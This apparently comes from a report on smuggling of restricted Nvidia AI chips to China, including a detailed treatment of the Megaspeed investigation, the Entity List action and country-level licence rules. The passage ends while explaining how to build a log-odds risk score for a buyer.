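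Epoch AI's two methods also overlap. Five cases, totaling about 9,300 chips, appear in both its table of diverted chips and its table of sales in China. The Financial Times's report and the Super Micro indictment may also cover some of the same servers. Epoch AI averages the two methods' estimates instead of adding them, so the overlap doesn't cause double counting. But if a broker exaggerated a deal that appears in both tables, the exaggeration raises both estimates.

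The table of cases may also count some chips twice, because it lists brokers alongside the companies that may have supplied them. Epoch AI checked the most important pair, Megaspeed and Company-1, and concluded that they appear to be different companies with different suppliers.

### Checks against other records

Trade statistics provide evidence that doesn't depend on dealers or prosecutors. Writing for Epoch AI, Juniewicz found in *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. If the $3.2 billion difference were all H100 servers at the price in the Earthmade case, it would represent about 91,000 chips. The Malaysian route could then account for about a fifth of Epoch AI's median estimate of 466,000 chips.

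Smuggling is a reasonable explanation for the gap, since an importer in China has little reason to hide the servers from Chinese customs. But servers built in Malaysia and sold through Hong Kong would also produce a gap, and some may be ordinary servers. The figures make Epoch AI's estimate somewhat more believable but don't confirm it.

Public documents cover almost none of the estimated trade. C4ADS found $13.4 million in chips in trade data. At about $31,000 a chip, the average in the Super Micro row, Epoch AI's median estimate would be worth $14 billion, roughly a thousand times as much. C4ADS's count was bound to be low, but nobody has published shipping records for most of the chips in these totals.

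Seizures are also small. Malaysian customs has linked one network to seizures worth just over $25 million in at least five cases, according to Tom's Hardware's *Malaysia seizes $12 million worth of advanced AI chips*. That is under 1% of the $3.2 billion gap, though the two latest seizures came in 2026 and the gap covers earlier years. Small seizures are compatible with a 25% detection rate, because investigators usually learn of shipments after they arrive.

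### New claims since November 2026

Neither Epoch AI nor Grunewald and Fist seem to have published a revised total by early December 2026, but several new claims would affect the estimates. Nvidia says it visited more warehouses and found "substantially" all of Megaspeed's chips, which is the new claim most favourable to the company. Grunewald (2026), in *What’s going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?*, notes that Nvidia hasn't said how many chips it found in those warehouses. If Nvidia is right, the Megaspeed row should be close to zero, and the result at 25% detection falls from 610,000 to about 430,000.

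Another claim could raise the estimate. According to Grunewald, two people who know a Megaspeed executive told The Information that she had helped arrange shipments of about 240,000 banned chips into China. It is unclear how many of these were Megaspeed's. If they were all separate and each counted as just one H100, the alleged total would rise from 282,000 to 522,000. The simple formula at 25% detection would then give 1.67 million, above the top of Epoch AI's range.

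That sum mistakenly assumes that outsiders still know about only a quarter of the smuggling after discovering nearly twice as much as before. A big discovery can mean that there is more smuggling than researchers thought, or that less of it remains hidden. If the assumed detection rate stays fixed, every new case raises the estimate of undiscovered smuggling, so anyone who adds cases to the table should also reconsider the rate.

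Most new cases add little to the total. GZERO Media's *How China gets the AI chips it’s not supposed to have* reports that the 74 servers that allegedly reached China in the Taiwanese case were worth roughly $40 million. At eight chips each, they would add about 600 chips to the table's total of 157,000.

The largest public figure comes from the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, whose *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) says that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips ended up in China. SemiAnalysis gave no number of chips, so Tom's Hardware, in *Mass smuggling of Nvidia AI GPUs could be the underlying cause*, calculated that this would be about 2.1 million chips if all were H200s, at 700 watts each, or 1.5 million if all were B200s, at 1,000 watts each. That would be 2.1 million to 3.75 million H100-equivalents, far above the upper end of Epoch AI's estimate.

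But the conversion counts only the power of the chips themselves. If the 1.5 gigawatts includes the rest of each server, and a server with eight H100s draws 10 kilowatts, the figure would be about 1.2 million H100s, which is within Epoch AI's range. The SemiAnalysis figure may also include chips that arrived in 2026. It comes from a model that tracks where chips go after production, so it could be a valuable check on the other estimates if SemiAnalysis published enough detail. According to Tom's Hardware, SemiAnalysis also claims that the Commerce Department has reached a similar conclusion. If that is true, BIS may already have access to a better figure than anyone outside the government.

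### What a total can decide

A rough total is enough when the decision would be the same anywhere in the range. Grunewald and Fist used their estimate to argue that Congress should raise BIS's budget from $191 million to $313 million. They calculated that penalties on 2,100 smuggled H100s a year would cover the increase. That is 1.5% of their median of 140,000 chips, or 12% if the true number is 17,000. BIS might not be able to penalize 12%, because it would struggle to collect fines from shell companies abroad. The comparison with smugglers' resources depends less on the total. At 100,000 chips a year, Grunewald and Fist put smugglers' gross profits at $900 million, against the $55 million that BIS spends on enforcement. At 17,000 chips, the profits would still be about $150 million.

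Totals can also help officials set priorities. If smuggling supplies around a fifth of China's domestic computing power, intelligence agencies have good reason to spend more time on it. Totals can support rules for whole countries too, because such rules don't accuse any particular buyer, though officials need figures for each country to write them. BIS's November 2026 licence requirement covers Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil. In ChinaTalk's *BIS (Finally) Takes a Stand*, the former White House official Chris McGuire said that the four Asian countries were among the world's eight largest importers of AI chips relative to their economies. Large imports could reflect renting instead of smuggling, but the new rule deals with both.

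The estimates are not a sound basis for judging whether a policy has worked. Epoch AI's median roughly tripled, from 159,000 H100-equivalents in 2024 to 480,000 in 2025, but the estimated number of chips rose by only about two-thirds, from 169,000 to 280,000. The ranges for the two years overlap so much that there may have been no increase. The quarterly figures are even less suitable. For 2024, Epoch AI divided its annual estimate according to how many H100s Nvidia was making each quarter, so the rise from quarter to quarter is an assumption.

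An estimate of the total number of smuggled chips doesn't help regulators decide whether a particular company diverts chips. It doesn't even supply a base rate, because the share of chips that are smuggled is different from the share of companies that smuggle them. Two companies account for nine-tenths of Epoch AI's alleged total. If two out of 1,000 buyers diverted 20% of the chips sold in a region, a buyer picked at random would have a 0.2% chance of being a smuggler.

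Officials need a firm's records to act against it. In May 2025, the Commerce Department asked Nvidia for its sales records as part of the Megaspeed inquiry, and the next month it did an on-site check with the Singaporean authorities, according to MeriTalk's *Commerce, Justice Detail Megaspeed Probe; AI Chip Controls Tighten*.

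## Megaspeed, one company seen through every kind of evidence

Megaspeed International is a Singapore company that buys Nvidia servers, puts them in data centres in Malaysia and Indonesia, and rents out the computing power, apparently mostly to Chinese customers. Two governments, Nvidia, several newspapers and a few research groups have looked into it, so the case includes almost every kind of evidence except evidence from a trial. The US Justice Department is criminally investigating the company but had not charged it by early December 2026. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing.

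The case involves three separate accusations. Some officials suspect that Megaspeed sent restricted chips to China, which would be smuggling. Some doubt that it is really a Singaporean company. If it has a Chinese parent, it would have needed a licence even for chips that stayed in Malaysia. Others believe that its former chief executive, Alice Huang, worked with Chinese intelligence. Any of these accusations could be true without the others, but people often treat evidence for one as evidence for another.

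### 2023 and 2024: a new company buys a lot of servers

Megaspeed began as the Singapore arm of 7Road, a Chinese gaming company. Thairath Online's *Who is Megaspeed?* (2025), which summarises a Bloomberg investigation, reports that 7Road sold the business to a British Virgin Islands company that Alice Huang controlled. In November 2023 she sold it to a shell company belonging to Tan Yong Pong, a Singaporean, and four days later Nvidia made Megaspeed an official cloud partner. Megaspeed ended that year with $5.7 million in cash.

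The United States also began requiring licences for Chinese-owned companies outside China that November. A Singaporean name on the register would then have suited someone hiding a Chinese owner, but also a company honestly cutting its Chinese ties. Nvidia's compliance staff concluded that Megaspeed had no Chinese shareholders. New York Times reporters went to the shell company's address for *A Mystery C.E.O. and Billions in Sales* (2025) and found an accounting firm whose staff didn't know how to reach Tan. C4ADS studied the ownership in 2026 and concluded only that the ultimate owners "may have ties" to China. On this evidence, a careful regulator could say that the ownership is obscure, but not that it is Chinese.

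The purchases are much better documented. Malaysian trade records show more than 200 shipments of restricted Nvidia technology, worth nearly $2 billion, to Megaspeed's subsidiary Speedmatrix between June 2024 and June 2025. Most came from Aivres, the American subsidiary of the blacklisted Chinese company Inspur. One early shipment contained $25.4 million of servers with H800 chips. That is a little odd, because Nvidia designed the H800 as a weaker chip for China, and a Malaysian buyer could have bought the stronger H100. The supplier may just have been clearing stock it could no longer sell in China, but an investigator should ask about it.

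The Commerce Department opened its inquiry in 2024 after its own monitoring turned up suspicious activity, according to a joint statement by Commerce and Justice on 16 November 2026, which Legal 500's *The Megaspeed Investigation* (2026) describes. In September 2024 a BIS official visited a data centre in Malaysia and found Megaspeed's Nvidia equipment still in boxes, three people told The New York Times. Boxed servers are a warning sign, but Megaspeed's large deliveries had started only about three months earlier, so the data centre may have been behind schedule. The visit justified a second one but produced no evidence that any chip had left Malaysia.

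### 2025: two inquiries and a cut-off

Singapore's police and customs began their own investigation in February 2025. According to the Ministry of Home Affairs' *Singapore’s Investigations into Alice Huang (Huang Le) and Megaspeed International Pte Ltd* (2026), investigators suspected several companies, including Megaspeed, of making false declarations when they bought servers. The companies had exported the servers through Singapore to Malaysia, and the police wanted to know whether the servers had then gone elsewhere.

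The ministry says no foreign government asked for this investigation. If so, two governments became suspicious of the same company separately, which is better evidence than one government's suspicion. But the sources disagree about whether Singapore had heard from US officials first. People who spoke to The New York Times said US officials told Singapore, Malaysia and Nvidia of their concerns about Megaspeed after the September 2024 visit. The ministry says Singapore first learned of American interest in the company on 24 June 2025.

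Both accounts could be honest, since an American diplomat might have mentioned Megaspeed to one Singaporean office without the police hearing of it. Each side also benefits from its version, because the Americans look better if they gave an early warning and Singapore looks better if it acted alone. A dated note of the conversation would settle the matter. Until one turns up, an official shouldn't count the two inquiries as independent.

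In May 2025 Commerce asked Nvidia for records of its direct and indirect sales to Megaspeed. The indirect sales mattered because so many of the servers had come through Aivres.

BIS then carried out a post-shipment verification at Megaspeed in Singapore on 24 June, with Alice Huang present. Singapore's police interviewed her the same day and took her passport. Neither government has published the result of the check. According to the ministry, the servers never entered the Singapore market, so the inspectors probably saw an office and its records rather than the servers. Even a favourable rating from that visit would be weak evidence of what was in the Malaysian data centres.

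Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list the same month. The joint statement gives no reason, and a supplier that has just received a government request for records might drop a customer out of caution. The decision is therefore weak evidence of diversion, but it is more useful for judging what Nvidia said afterwards. In October 2025 Nvidia told The New York Times that Megaspeed was running "a small commercial cloud" and that its staff had found no evidence of diversion. It also confirmed that Megaspeed hadn't placed an order for months, but didn't explain why. All of this may have been true, but Nvidia didn't mention that it had put Megaspeed on the list four months earlier.

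It's unclear how well Nvidia's ban worked. According to RedState's *Commerce Praises Lutnick While Dodging the Biggest Question in the Nvidia Scandal* (2026), the former White House official Chris McGuire says that Megaspeed kept buying chips, and has asked whether the ban covered its subsidiaries. Customs records lend his claim some support, as Crypto News Navigator, summarising Bloomberg, reports that another batch of Blackwells arrived in November 2025. These could have been an old order, or servers from a reseller that the ban didn't cover.

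### October 2025: what the newspaper could see

The New York Times' report made the investigation public. Its reporters visited sites in four countries and interviewed more than 30 people. They found that Speedmatrix's registered address was a run-down shopfront with a construction company's sign. The subsidiary also had an office in a shopping mall, where an administrator couldn't say what the company did. At the Singapore headquarters, the reporters found two employees. One said that most of the directors lived in China and most of the clients were Chinese.

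Any supplier should have asked questions about a customer like this. The description fits either a front for smuggling or a company that rents computing power to Chinese customers and needs few local staff. The newspaper reported that US officials suspected some chips had gone to China but had no conclusive evidence. A regulator could grade the claim about imports B2, because the reporters had trade records, and the claim of smuggling no higher than B3.

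Other people soon repeated or acted on the report. A letter that Senator Cotton's office published takes its account of the boxed chips, the empty offices and the purchases through Inspur's subsidiary from the report, so it adds no evidence. Tom's Hardware reported that Bridge Data Centres, a landlord owned by the investment firm Bain Capital, removed Megaspeed as a tenant. Bridge was raising billions of dollars to expand, and lenders dislike tenants with bad publicity, whether or not the allegations are true.

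### December 2025: 136,000 chips imported, 86,000 found

Bloomberg compared Megaspeed's imports with what Nvidia could find. Customs records from Malaysia and Indonesia showed that Megaspeed imported $4.6 billion of Nvidia hardware, containing at least 136,000 chips, between 2023 and November 2025. Nvidia's staff had visited the company's sites and catalogued Megaspeed-owned equipment equivalent to about 86,000 chips, according to a passage that Epoch AI quotes. The difference is about 50,000 chips, or 37% of the imports. The New York Times' lower figure of $2 billion doesn't conflict with this, because it covers one subsidiary over one year.

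The breakdown by model is harder to explain. According to the summaries of Bloomberg's article, more than half of the imported chips, or at least 68,000, were Blackwells, but Nvidia's staff reportedly saw only a few thousand of them. That would leave more than 60,000 Blackwells missing, which is more than the whole gap. Roughly 80,000 of the 86,000 chips that Nvidia catalogued would also have to be older models, but the records show that Megaspeed imported at most 68,000 of those.

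These numbers can't all describe the same chips on the same date. Perhaps "more than half" refers to value, or the count of a few thousand Blackwells comes from an earlier visit, or Megaspeed obtained some older chips that aren't in the customs records. Before relying on the 50,000 figure, an official should ask Nvidia for the date of each visit and a list of what its staff saw, by model and serial number.

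Even if the gap is real, the missing chips may never have gone to China:

| Innocent explanation | Evidence that would test it |
|---|---|
| The servers were in warehouses, waiting for a data centre to open | Warehouse receipts, the construction schedule and a visit |
| They were in data centres that Nvidia's staff didn't visit | Leases and electricity bills |
| A customer or lender owned them, and Nvidia counted only Megaspeed's own | Title documents and customer contracts |
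| They moved between Malaysia and Indonesia, and the import total includes them twice | Serial numbers on both countries' declarations |
| Megaspeed resold them lawfully in the region or returned faulty ones | Invoices, and confirmation from whoever received them |
| They arrived after Nvidia's staff had finished counting | Delivery dates |
| Someone made a mistake when converting servers and racks into chips | The list of models |

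Electricity use is probably the quickest test. A server with eight H100s draws about 10 kilowatts, so 136,000 chips would need at least 170 megawatts, while 86,000 would need about 108. According to Tom's Hardware, Bloomberg had already noticed that Megaspeed's declared data-centre capacity looked too small for its imports. If the utilities' records show only enough power for 86,000 chips, the rest were not running at those sites, though they might still have been in boxes.

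Nvidia says the missing chips were in warehouses and that it has since found "substantially" all of Megaspeed's chips there, but it hasn't given a number. That may be true, but a company that earns its money by renting out chips would need a good reason to leave so many of them switched off. Most of the Blackwells had arrived more than six months before Bloomberg's article, and Epoch AI values the missing chips at about $1.7 billion.

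Bloomberg found no clear evidence of illegal transfers, according to Thairath Online. Megaspeed responded that the article could cause misunderstandings. In a statement dated 12 November 2026, it said it had hired an American law firm to count its processors (Mohan, 2026, *Chinese Firm Founded by Alice Huang Acquired Smuggled Nvidia Chips*). A count by the company's own lawyers would be much stronger evidence if BIS could check a random sample of the chips.

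### February 2026: insufficient evidence in Singapore

After consulting the Attorney-General's Chambers, Singapore's police concluded in February 2026 that they had too little evidence that Alice Huang had committed any offence over the suspected false declarations. They also concluded that she had knowingly given them inaccurate information to play down her role in Megaspeed. They gave her a stern warning, returned her passport and barred her from coming back. Their investigation of Megaspeed and six other people continues, but none of the six has been in Singapore since it began.

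The conclusion doesn't clear Megaspeed. It concerns one person and possible offences under Singapore's law, and the police may have lacked evidence because they couldn't get the records. The Ministry of Home Affairs says the server maker Super Micro gave "limited cooperation". Singapore raised this with US authorities on 7 July 2025, and since September 2025 its police have repeatedly asked the Justice Department and the FBI for help, but the ministry says they have received little. *Alice Huang barred from re-entering Singapore after providing inaccurate information to police* (Koh, 2026) links the lack of evidence directly to the limited information from the United States and other countries.

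American prosecutors may have been protecting their own case, since they charged three men linked to Super Micro in March 2026. It is also unclear what Super Micro's records would show about Megaspeed, whose reported suppliers are Aivres and Nvidia. Singapore is investigating several companies, so the records may concern one of the others. The two governments may now be cooperating more closely. Singapore said on 16 November 2026 that it had agreed to continue consultations on the Megaspeed investigation, according to HK01's *美商務部聯手司法部查Megaspeed 澄清調查遭拖延傳聞*.

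The inaccurate information is some evidence against Alice Huang, but it doesn't point specifically to smuggling. She might have played down her role to hide shipments to China, to hide who controlled the company, or to get out of a police investigation. The information is most relevant to the question of ownership. On paper, she stopped being managing director in November 2023 and Tan's shell company owned the business, but the ministry says she was chief executive, chairperson and "one of the key controllers" when the police investigated her. If that is right, Nvidia's conclusion about who owned Megaspeed may have depended on documents that didn't show who ran it.

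### November 2026: much larger numbers

Two new figures were much larger than Bloomberg's gap. Two people who know Alice Huang told The Information that she had helped arrange shipments of about 240,000 banned chips into China. In early December, Reuters reported on internal documents that record $13.3 billion in contracts for Nvidia hardware.

| Figure | What it counts | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
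| 50,000 chips | Imports that Nvidia's staff hadn't found | Customs records minus Nvidia's count |
| 240,000 chips | Alleged shipments into China that Alice Huang helped arrange | Two unnamed acquaintances |
| $4.6 billion | Hardware that Megaspeed imported | Customs records |
| $13.3 billion | Contracts that Megaspeed recorded in 2024 and 2025 | Internal documents |

The 240,000 chips are nearly five times the gap. They also exceed Megaspeed's recorded imports by 104,000, so those imports couldn't account for them even if the company had sent every chip to China. Possible explanations are that Alice Huang also worked with other companies, that the customs records are badly incomplete, or that her acquaintances exaggerated.

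The $13.3 billion is nearly three times the value of the imports, but it covers more than deliveries. Head Topics' *Megaspeed Recorded 13.3 Billion Dollars in Nvidia AI Hardware Contracts* explains that the documents cover 110 contract approvals, which include customer deposits, data-centre agreements and loans as well as equipment orders. One entry is a refundable deposit of $2.12 billion for 615 computing systems, and another is a $1.52 billion order for 440 Blackwell systems. Both work out at about $3.45 million a system and amend the same agreement, so they may partly cover the same machines. It would therefore be meaningless to divide the $13.3 billion by the average price of Megaspeed's imported chips, which would give about 390,000 chips.

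These contracts look more like renting than smuggling. The customer in both entries is Apex Enterprise Solutions, a Singapore subsidiary of the Chinese technology company Alibaba, and the agreement is for computing power. Reuters had reported that Apex paid about $4.2 billion in advance to Megaspeed and other companies. Such payments would explain how a company with $5.7 million in cash could buy servers worth billions. Renting doesn't rule out smuggling, because a company can rent out most of its servers and divert the rest. The documents don't name the final users or show any hardware reaching China.

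### Loan papers from a Shanghai data centre

The best public evidence of chips in China concerns companies connected to Megaspeed. On 13 November, Bloomberg reported that a Chinese company founded by Alice Huang had obtained smuggled Nvidia chips for a Shanghai data centre with links to Megaspeed. A person with knowledge of the matter said that some of the servers had first gone to Aperia, the company in Singapore's fraud case. Mohan points out that the opening of Bloomberg's article doesn't establish how the chips reached China or whether Alice Huang was involved.

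Two weeks later Bloomberg reported on newer chips, in an article published in The Straits Times as *Nvidia Blackwell tech used at China site tied to Alice Huang*. The company Shanghai Shuoyao had offered a rack of 72 Blackwell chips as security for a loan of 96 million yuan. The rack was at a Shanghai site called the Yangtze River Delta Project. The reporters entered the rack's serial number in a public warranty database, which identified the manufacturer as Gigabyte and gave a matching model.

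A serial number that matches a real rack makes it unlikely that the borrower invented or exaggerated its collateral. The database can't show where the rack is, so the loan filing is still the evidence for its location. Gigabyte declined to tell Bloomberg who first bought the rack. BIS could demand the buyer's name from any company under its jurisdiction that handled the sale, and the record of that sale may now be the most useful one to look for.

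Megaspeed has an indirect connection with the site. Shanghai Shuoyao confirms being one of Megaspeed's service providers. In 2024 Megaspeed showed investors a picture of the project, presented it as its own largest data centre, and didn't name the country. Bloomberg has no evidence that Megaspeed diverted chips there.

A customs record shows that Shanghai Kezhan, another company at the site, received an $11 million air shipment from Malaysia in May 2025. The Chinese news outlet Caixin says that Alice Huang controls the Japanese firm that owns most of Shanghai Kezhan. The paperwork listed the goods as "storage chassis", but the product code was for computing servers. Each unit cost $264,108, far too much for a storage chassis but close to the $281,000 that an H100 server cost in the Earthmade case. At that price, the shipment was about 42 units. If each held eight chips, the total would be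 about 340, less than 1% of Bloomberg's gap.

A regulator could reasonably conclude that restricted chips reached a data centre with ties to Alice Huang and Megaspeed. It is still unknown who sent the chips or whether they were connected to the missing 50,000.

### The argument over whether Alice Huang was a spy

Megaspeed became front-page news in November because of reports that US officials suspected Alice Huang of spying, and reports of a relationship between her and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang. He resigned on 12 November, and the board brought him back 11 days later. China calls the spying accusations "groundless".

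According to Reuters' *US officials divided over Chinese spying claims after Jensen Huang's return*, American agencies have collected intelligence on her contacts with people associated with China's Ministry of State Security. Officials agree on the facts but not on what they mean. A classified memo by Marco Rubio, the secretary of state and national security adviser, reportedly indicated that the ministry had recruited her, potentially as an asset. The FBI thinks the intelligence doesn't show her to be an officer or an asset. The CIA reportedly thinks it doesn't clearly show that she had or passed on sensitive information, but that new evidence may emerge.

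CNN had found a similar split earlier in the month. Some officials at ODNI thought the label "Chinese spy" was inaccurate and "over-torqued", according to NDTV Profit's *Is The Spy Narrative Falling Apart?*. Others found it hard to believe that a successful Chinese businesswoman so close to Nvidia was not working for Beijing. CNN also heard of intercepted messages suggesting that someone close to her or to Nvidia was a source of information for Chinese intelligence. From this account, it is unclear who the source was or whether that person knew where the information was going.

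The CIA's director, John Ratcliffe, then "broadly confirmed" her ties to Chinese intelligence, according to a New York Times report of 5 December quoted in Political Wire's *CIA Director Confirms Alice Huang’s Chinese Spy Ties* (2026). Ratcliffe is a named source, but "ties" could mean that she was recruited, or only that she had the contacts officials had already agreed on. A Chinese executive who buys billions of dollars' worth of strategic goods might well meet people from the security services without working for them.

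Ratcliffe also emphasised that all Chinese nationals have to share information with their country's intelligence services, a point that Geraghty (2026) discusses in *Enough With the Implausible ‘Alice Huang Might Not Be a Spy’ Spin*. This has a likelihood ratio of 1 as evidence about Huang in particular, because it applies equally to every Chinese national. It is a better argument for being cautious about what such a person might learn than for claiming that she was a spy.

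An export regulator can leave much of this argument to the spy agencies. Proof that the ministry had recruited her would make smuggling more likely, especially if the ministry does help companies obtain chips, but it wouldn't show that any server had left Malaysia. Singapore never investigated her for espionage.

### 23 November 2026: the Entity List

BIS added Megaspeed and six other companies in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand to the Entity List on 23 November. Eastland and Diaz's *US blacklists Megaspeed, firm at centre of Nvidia chip-smuggling probe* quotes the reason as a "significant risk of these entities being or becoming involved in the diversion" of advanced chips. A listing doesn't require a finding that a company has smuggled anything, and the words "or becoming" make clear that BIS wasn't announcing one about Megaspeed. The departments' joint statement a week earlier was just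 as careful, promising action over "any criminal conduct that may have occurred" (Hindustan Times, *New US investigation report reveals Nvidia placed Megaspeed on its ‘no sell’*).

Alibaba called the listing of Apex, one of the other six companies, "erroneous" and said Apex had never diverted restricted chips, according to NextShark's *U.S. blacklists Megaspeed, the Nvidia chip buyer in the Huang scandal*. BIS didn't quite accuse Apex of diversion, though, and a company that has never diverted chips can still pose a risk. But BIS gave the same public reason for all seven companies, so Alibaba can't tell which facts about Apex it has to rebut. The Korea Times' *US blacklists Megaspeed cloud company linked to Nvidia scandal* (2026) reports that a Commerce official said only that all six had some link to Megaspeed, which would be true of any large customer.

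BIS and McGuire also disagree about the listing's practical effect. BIS left out a footnote it has often used to cover foreign-made goods, and McGuire argued that the listing therefore wouldn't stop Megaspeed from buying chips made in Taiwan. BIS rejected this and said that exporting advanced AI chips to Megaspeed was now unlawful wherever they were made. Tom's Hardware's *US blacklists Megaspeed, but leaves potential loophole for lower-performance chips* mostly supports BIS, because a separate rule already covers advanced chips worldwide. Megaspeed had also needed a licence for such chips in Southeast Asia since 19 November. The listing mainly meant that BIS, which had decided licence applications case by case, would now expect to refuse them. Malaysia went further and said it would tell its data centres not to host or serve any of the seven companies.

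Critics in both parties say Commerce acted far too late. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said four agencies had wanted Megaspeed on the list for months and that Commerce "had the pen". The Republican senator Pete Ricketts demanded an explanation for the delay. MeriTalk reported that Senator Maria Cantwell, a Democrat, had written to Commerce on 15 November, accusing it of ignoring repeated national security warnings. The joint statement credits Commerce with opening the investigation in 2024 but doesn't explain why no listing followed. President Trump's explanation was that the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, had been careful not to upset China.

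Commerce could have had a better reason not to list Megaspeed. RedState, a partisan site citing The New York Times, reports that sometime after August 2025 the Justice Department asked Commerce's agents to pause their work, perhaps to avoid alerting suspects. But by the end of June 2025 BIS had already interviewed Megaspeed's chief executive and Nvidia had put the company on its no-sell list, so a listing would hardly have surprised anyone at Megaspeed.

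BIS listed Megaspeed after two weeks of intense political pressure, and its public reason for the listing cited no new evidence. The timing therefore doesn't show that the case against the company had become stronger. The company's earlier absence from the list also wasn't a sign that officials trusted it, because BIS had added nobody since October 2025.

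## Turning the evidence into a risk score

A risk score is a number or grade that ranks companies, shipments or countries by how likely diversion is. Four agencies reportedly wanted Megaspeed on the Entity List for months while Commerce held back, and outsiders can't tell which evidence the two sides weighed differently. A score would have required each agency to write down how much weight it gave the boxed servers and the obscure ownership, though it wouldn't have settled the dispute, which was partly about relations with China.

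### Lists, ratings and targeting systems

The oldest tool, BIS's *Supplement No. 3 to Part 732*, lists 29 red flags, such as a small bakery ordering lasers or a freight company named as the final destination. The flags aren't weighted, so an exporter must make inquiries whether it finds one or ten. If it finds a good explanation, it can go ahead. If it is still worried, it should drop the sale or take the matter to BIS.

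This suits a sales manager deciding on one order, but it's little help to an official choosing which of 1,000 buyers to inspect. BIS's 2025 guidance on AI chips has the same limitation, and some of its items overlap. BIS tells suppliers to check whether a customer was incorporated after October 2022, and also lists having received no advanced chips before that date as a red flag. Every company that fits the first description also fits the second, so giving a point for each would count the same fact twice.

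It's unclear whether the last of the 29 flags, which concerns customers partly owned by companies on the Entity List, applies. BIS's text shows it as suspended until 9 November 2026, and BIS has since extended the suspension of the rule that introduced it to 10 January 2027. Crowell & Moring's *BIS Extends Suspension Of Affiliates Rule Through January 10, 2027* (2026) advises that the duty still applies, but BIS's own text is the better authority.

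That rule would also create a simple ownership test, extending restrictions on listed companies to any foreign company they own 50% or more of. According to National Law Review's *BIS's 50% Rule*, stakes of 30% and 20% held by two listed companies would together meet the threshold, but control through board seats alone would not count. Commercial databases from firms such as Sayari and Kharon go further, flagging many kinds of links to restricted companies. They draw mostly on company registers, trade records and sanctions lists. The firms don't seem to have published error rates for chip diversion, so buyers can't tell how many honest companies get a bad rating.

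US Customs and Border Protection scores cargo with its Automated Targeting System, which compares shipping data with law-enforcement records and applies weighted rules. The government has disclosed what kinds of data the system uses but keeps the weights secret. In 2012 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, recommended that customs regularly assess how well its cargo targeting works. No published figure measures how well the system finds AI chips.

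BIS has also relied on a list made by outsiders. In July 2024 it advised exporters of certain goods that Russia needs for its weapons to check their customers against the Trade Integrity Project (Bureau of Industry and Security, *BIS Issues Guidance on Addressing Export Diversion Risks*, 2024). This British non-governmental project uses open-source data to find companies outside Russia that have shipped such goods there. BIS "strongly encourages" the check (quoted in Willkie, *BIS Warns of Diversion of US Goods to Russia*, 2024). A match doesn't forbid a sale, but BIS expects the exporter to examine the customer closely (Wiggin and Dana, 2024). Although the advice doesn't cover AI chips going to China, it shows that BIS is willing to base a warning on private research that anyone can look up.

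### Five countries with the same grade

The November 2026 licence requirement for Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil is in effect a risk grade for whole countries. BIS calls the risk of diversion there "higher-than-normal" in one part of the rule and "unacceptable" in another. These claims differ because a risk can be above average and still small.

Bureaucracy Times' *Washington Tightens AI Chip Controls in Five Countries, but Enforcement Questions Remain* (2026) notes that the rule does not break down the evidence by country. Some of the evidence on the four Asian countries is public. Matthias Hendrichs, who advises AI companies in Singapore, says in CNA's *US chip export curbs test Southeast Asia’s AI ambitions* that most reported cases of chips or computing power reaching Chinese companies in the past two years passed through Southeast Asia. But his claim covers rented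 computing power as well as smuggled chips, and reporters have looked hardest in that region.

Brazil's grade is harder to explain. The Brazilian Report's *Washington makes Brazil ask permission for AI chips* (2026) suggests that the reason may be a project at the port of Pecém, where TikTok plans a data centre. If so, the grade reflects who might use the chips in Brazil and is hardly evidence of smuggling.

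These grades reflect policy as well as risk. In July 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) upgraded the United Arab Emirates and approved its government and certain companies to receive AI chips without a licence. BIS's *News and Updates* (2026) cites as reasons the country's defence partnership with the United States, its support for an American military operation and its commitment to preventing diversion. According to the same page, the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote and directed the November rule, so the five-country list may not reflect BIS's own ranking.

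Companies with American headquarters or an American ultimate parent are exempt from the requirement if the exporter files monthly reports, according to A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026). A Singaporean research institute that wants its own chips therefore needs a licence, while an American-owned data centre nearby can be exempt. The commerce secretary can add countries after consulting the secretary of state or the national security adviser.

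According to HeadTopics' *US Tightens AI Chip Exports to Singapore and Malaysia*, Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, replied that his government knows how data centres in Singapore use their advanced chips and can help American officials check. His reply addresses a concern about chips inside Singapore, but it gives little information about traders there who buy servers and send them elsewhere. Those traders are probably the greater risk.

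### What BIS has to work with

No public document seems to describe BIS scoring chip buyers numerically. The poor software that its auditors criticised is an old problem. CSIS's *Improved Export Controls Enforcement Technology Needed for U.S. National Security*, a think-tank report written after the October 2022 controls, found that analysts relied mainly on Google searches and Excel, and that their main databases crashed routinely.

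More recent evidence comes from a letter that Senator Jim Banks sent BIS in May 2026, included in *Senator Banks Urges BIS to Modernize Technology to Strengthen Export Control Enforcement* (Office of Senator Jim Banks, 2026). Banks calls BIS's core software and databases antiquated. He gives the example of Huawei, which used a company called Sophgo to obtain millions of chip parts made by the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC. A firm that specializes in taking electronics apart discovered this and told TSMC, which told BIS. Banks also asks which commercial analysis tools BIS now uses, so he apparently didn't know.

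CSIS estimated that $25 million a year for five years would pay for modern tools and make analysts five to ten times as productive. Such tools could show, for example, that a supposed tractor maker has the same phone number as a supplier to Russia's military. Better software would help collect facts, but officials would still have to decide how much weight to give each one.

### Building a score for one buyer

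A risk score is simple enough to calculate in a spreadsheet. The example below uses an invented reseller in Penang, Quillon Compute, and invented ratios.

Officials first have to decide what to score. A customs officer inspecting a shipment needs a score for that shipment, but BIS mostly acts against companies. Quillon's score will be the probability that it, or any company under the same control, has sent restricted chips to China without a licence in the past year. Including sister companies makes it harder for a smuggler to start again under a new name. Renting and hidden Chinese ownership need separate scores, because evidence of either doesn't establish smuggling.

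Officials next set the base rate, which is the share of buyers like Quillon that divert chips. Suppose it is 20 in 1,000, or 2%, which is odds of 1 to 49. If officials choose a higher base rate for buyers in Malaysia, they can't later add points for Quillon's location.

Each piece of evidence then multiplies the odds by its likelihood ratio. Many people find it easier to add than to multiply, and logarithms make that possible, because the logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms. One convenient scale is:

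**points = 10 × log₁₀(likelihood ratio)**

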